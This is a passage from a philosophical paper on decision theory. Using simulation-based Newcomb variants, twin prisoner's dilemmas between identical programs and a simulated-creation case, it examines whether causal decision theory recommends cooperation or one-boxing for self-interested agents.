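The proofs also assume that different versions of the agent can randomise independently. Suppose you can pay $1 to take one of two boxes. The predictor has simulated you and put $3 in the box that the simulation didn't take, or in a random box if it took neither. If you and the simulation toss separate coins to choose a box, you gain 50 cents on average. If the two coins always land the same way, you will always pick the empty box, so the best policy is to take neither. But if an agent expects to take neither, taking a box offers a one-half chance of $3 for $1, so under CDT the agent should take one.

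### A simulation that cares only about itself

So far, every version of the agent has wanted the real agent to do well. A simulation that cares only about itself has no reason to want that, because the predictor will shut it down soon after it chooses, before it can spend any money. If you might be that simulation and care only about whichever one you are, one-boxing gains you nothing if you are simulated and loses you 1,000 if you are real.

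½ × 0 − ½ × 1,000 = −500

CDT recommends taking both, and a higher credence in being the simulation only makes the loss smaller.

Neal accepts this calculation but finds the attitude behind it bizarre, since the simulation's thoughts are almost identical to the real person's and it can never be sure it isn't that person. He also doubts that the attitude is coherent, because who you are changes from minute to minute. If you cared only about yourself and not about people who closely resemble you, you would have no reason to care about your future self.

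People usually care about their future selves because those selves will remember being them or will have the same body. But the real agent won't remember the simulation's deliberations and doesn't share its hardware. An agent can coherently care about its successors but not its duplicates, even if few people would feel that way. Decision theories also normally take an agent's goals as given, so a defence that works only for agents who care about their duplicates is limited. The problem disappears if the agent planned to give the money to charity, because both versions then want the same thing.

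### Two programs in separate rooms

Self-interest is harder to set aside when there is no predictor. In one version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the twins are identical, deterministic computer programs that are far apart and receive exactly the same inputs. Each wants money only for itself, and can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000. The programs can't do different things, so if one writes a sentence on its whiteboard, the same sentence appears on the other's.

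CDT is again the only one of the rules to recommend taking the $1,000, and the agent's uncertainty about which program it is doesn't change that. In Newcomb's problem, such uncertainty mattered because one version's act could benefit the person both versions cared about. Here, sending the money benefits only the other program, whichever one the agent is.

The case for cooperating also seems to survive small differences between the two. If one has a red hat and the other a blue one, and each knows its own colour, then each knows which one it is, but they will almost certainly still choose alike. Many people who favour one-boxing would also say that their reason never depended on uncertainty about being a simulation. If you could practise on Newcomb's boxes with toy money and found the opaque box full whenever you took it alone, you would probably want to take it alone with real money too,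 even without knowing how the predictor did it.

Neal defends defecting in a prisoner's dilemma between two similar embezzlers. If we pair people at random from one population, those who cooperate end up $1,000 worse off on average than those who defect. He attributes the feeling that the embezzlers should cooperate to moral discomfort with the assumption that neither cares about the other. But each program is paired with a twin that makes the same choice, so programs that cooperate always end up richer than programs that defect. A defender of CDT can still say that neither program controls its twin's choice, but that is the point in dispute.

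A better reply comes from Neal's question, elsewhere in the paper, of whether running the same program on two computers in identical surroundings produces two conscious beings or one. If there is only one, its decision causes both payments, and CDT recommends sending the money. But this doesn't help when the hats differ, since Neal suggests that even a barely visible difference in colour might mean there are two beings.

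Cooper and colleagues can handle the case with the hats because they let an agent give some credence to being a dependant whose observations differ from its own. They assign utility to whole histories, so Dorothea wants Dorothea to do well even if she is a simulation in Theodora's head. If the program with the red hat wants money for the program with the red hat, and thinks its choice is equally likely to determine either program's act, sending the money has the higher expected utility by 499,500, as in Newcomb's problem. This is the best reply available to CDT, but it covers only agents whose goals name a particular person. Ordinary self-interest seems closer to wanting money for "whichever one I am", and the objection succeeds for programs with that goal because they will still defect.

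### Prometheus as a simulator

The defence has both promise and limits when existence is at stake. Suppose Prometheus makes his predictions by simulating the person an embryo would become, up to the moment of choosing between Omega's boxes. You can't then infer that he created you from your certainty that you exist, since the simulated person is just as certain. Taking only Box B causes him to create someone if you are the simulation, but costs you $100 if you are real.

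Let s be your credence in being the simulation and V the value you place on the life that your choice would create. CDT recommends taking only Box B when

s × V > (1 − s) × 100

| Credence in being the simulation | V must be above |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100 |
| 1/4 | 300 |
| 1/10 | 900 |
| 1/100 | 9,900 |

If V is 1,000,000, a CDT agent needs only a one in 10,000 credence (s) that it is the predictor's simulation to take one box. It can therefore agree with UDT here without ignoring the fact that it exists. If Prometheus only checks a gene, there is no simulation, so s is 0 and the CDT agent takes both boxes.

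V is the value the simulated agent places on the new life, which it won't live itself. An agent that cares only about itself sets V at 0, so the condition fails for every s below 1. Even an agent that accepts Neal's appeal to sympathy may still take both boxes. The simulation in Newcomb's problem can help a person who already exists and whose past it remembers, whereas Prometheus's simulation can only bring a new person into existence. If it takes both boxes, that person never exists to be let down. To take one box, it has to think it good that such a person should live. A UDT agent that cares only about itself can instead appeal to the value of its own life, if it makes sense to compare that life with never existing.

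A simulation detailed enough to predict an adult's choice might have to include a childhood. If functionalism is true, the people Prometheus decides not to create will then have lived in his simulation until they reached for both boxes. This doesn't change UDT's comparison, because he runs the simulation whatever the policy is. A simulated person who hoped to go on living does lose out under the policy of taking both boxes, but taking only Box B wouldn't have saved them, because Prometheus ends the simulation either way and whoever he then creates is somebody else.
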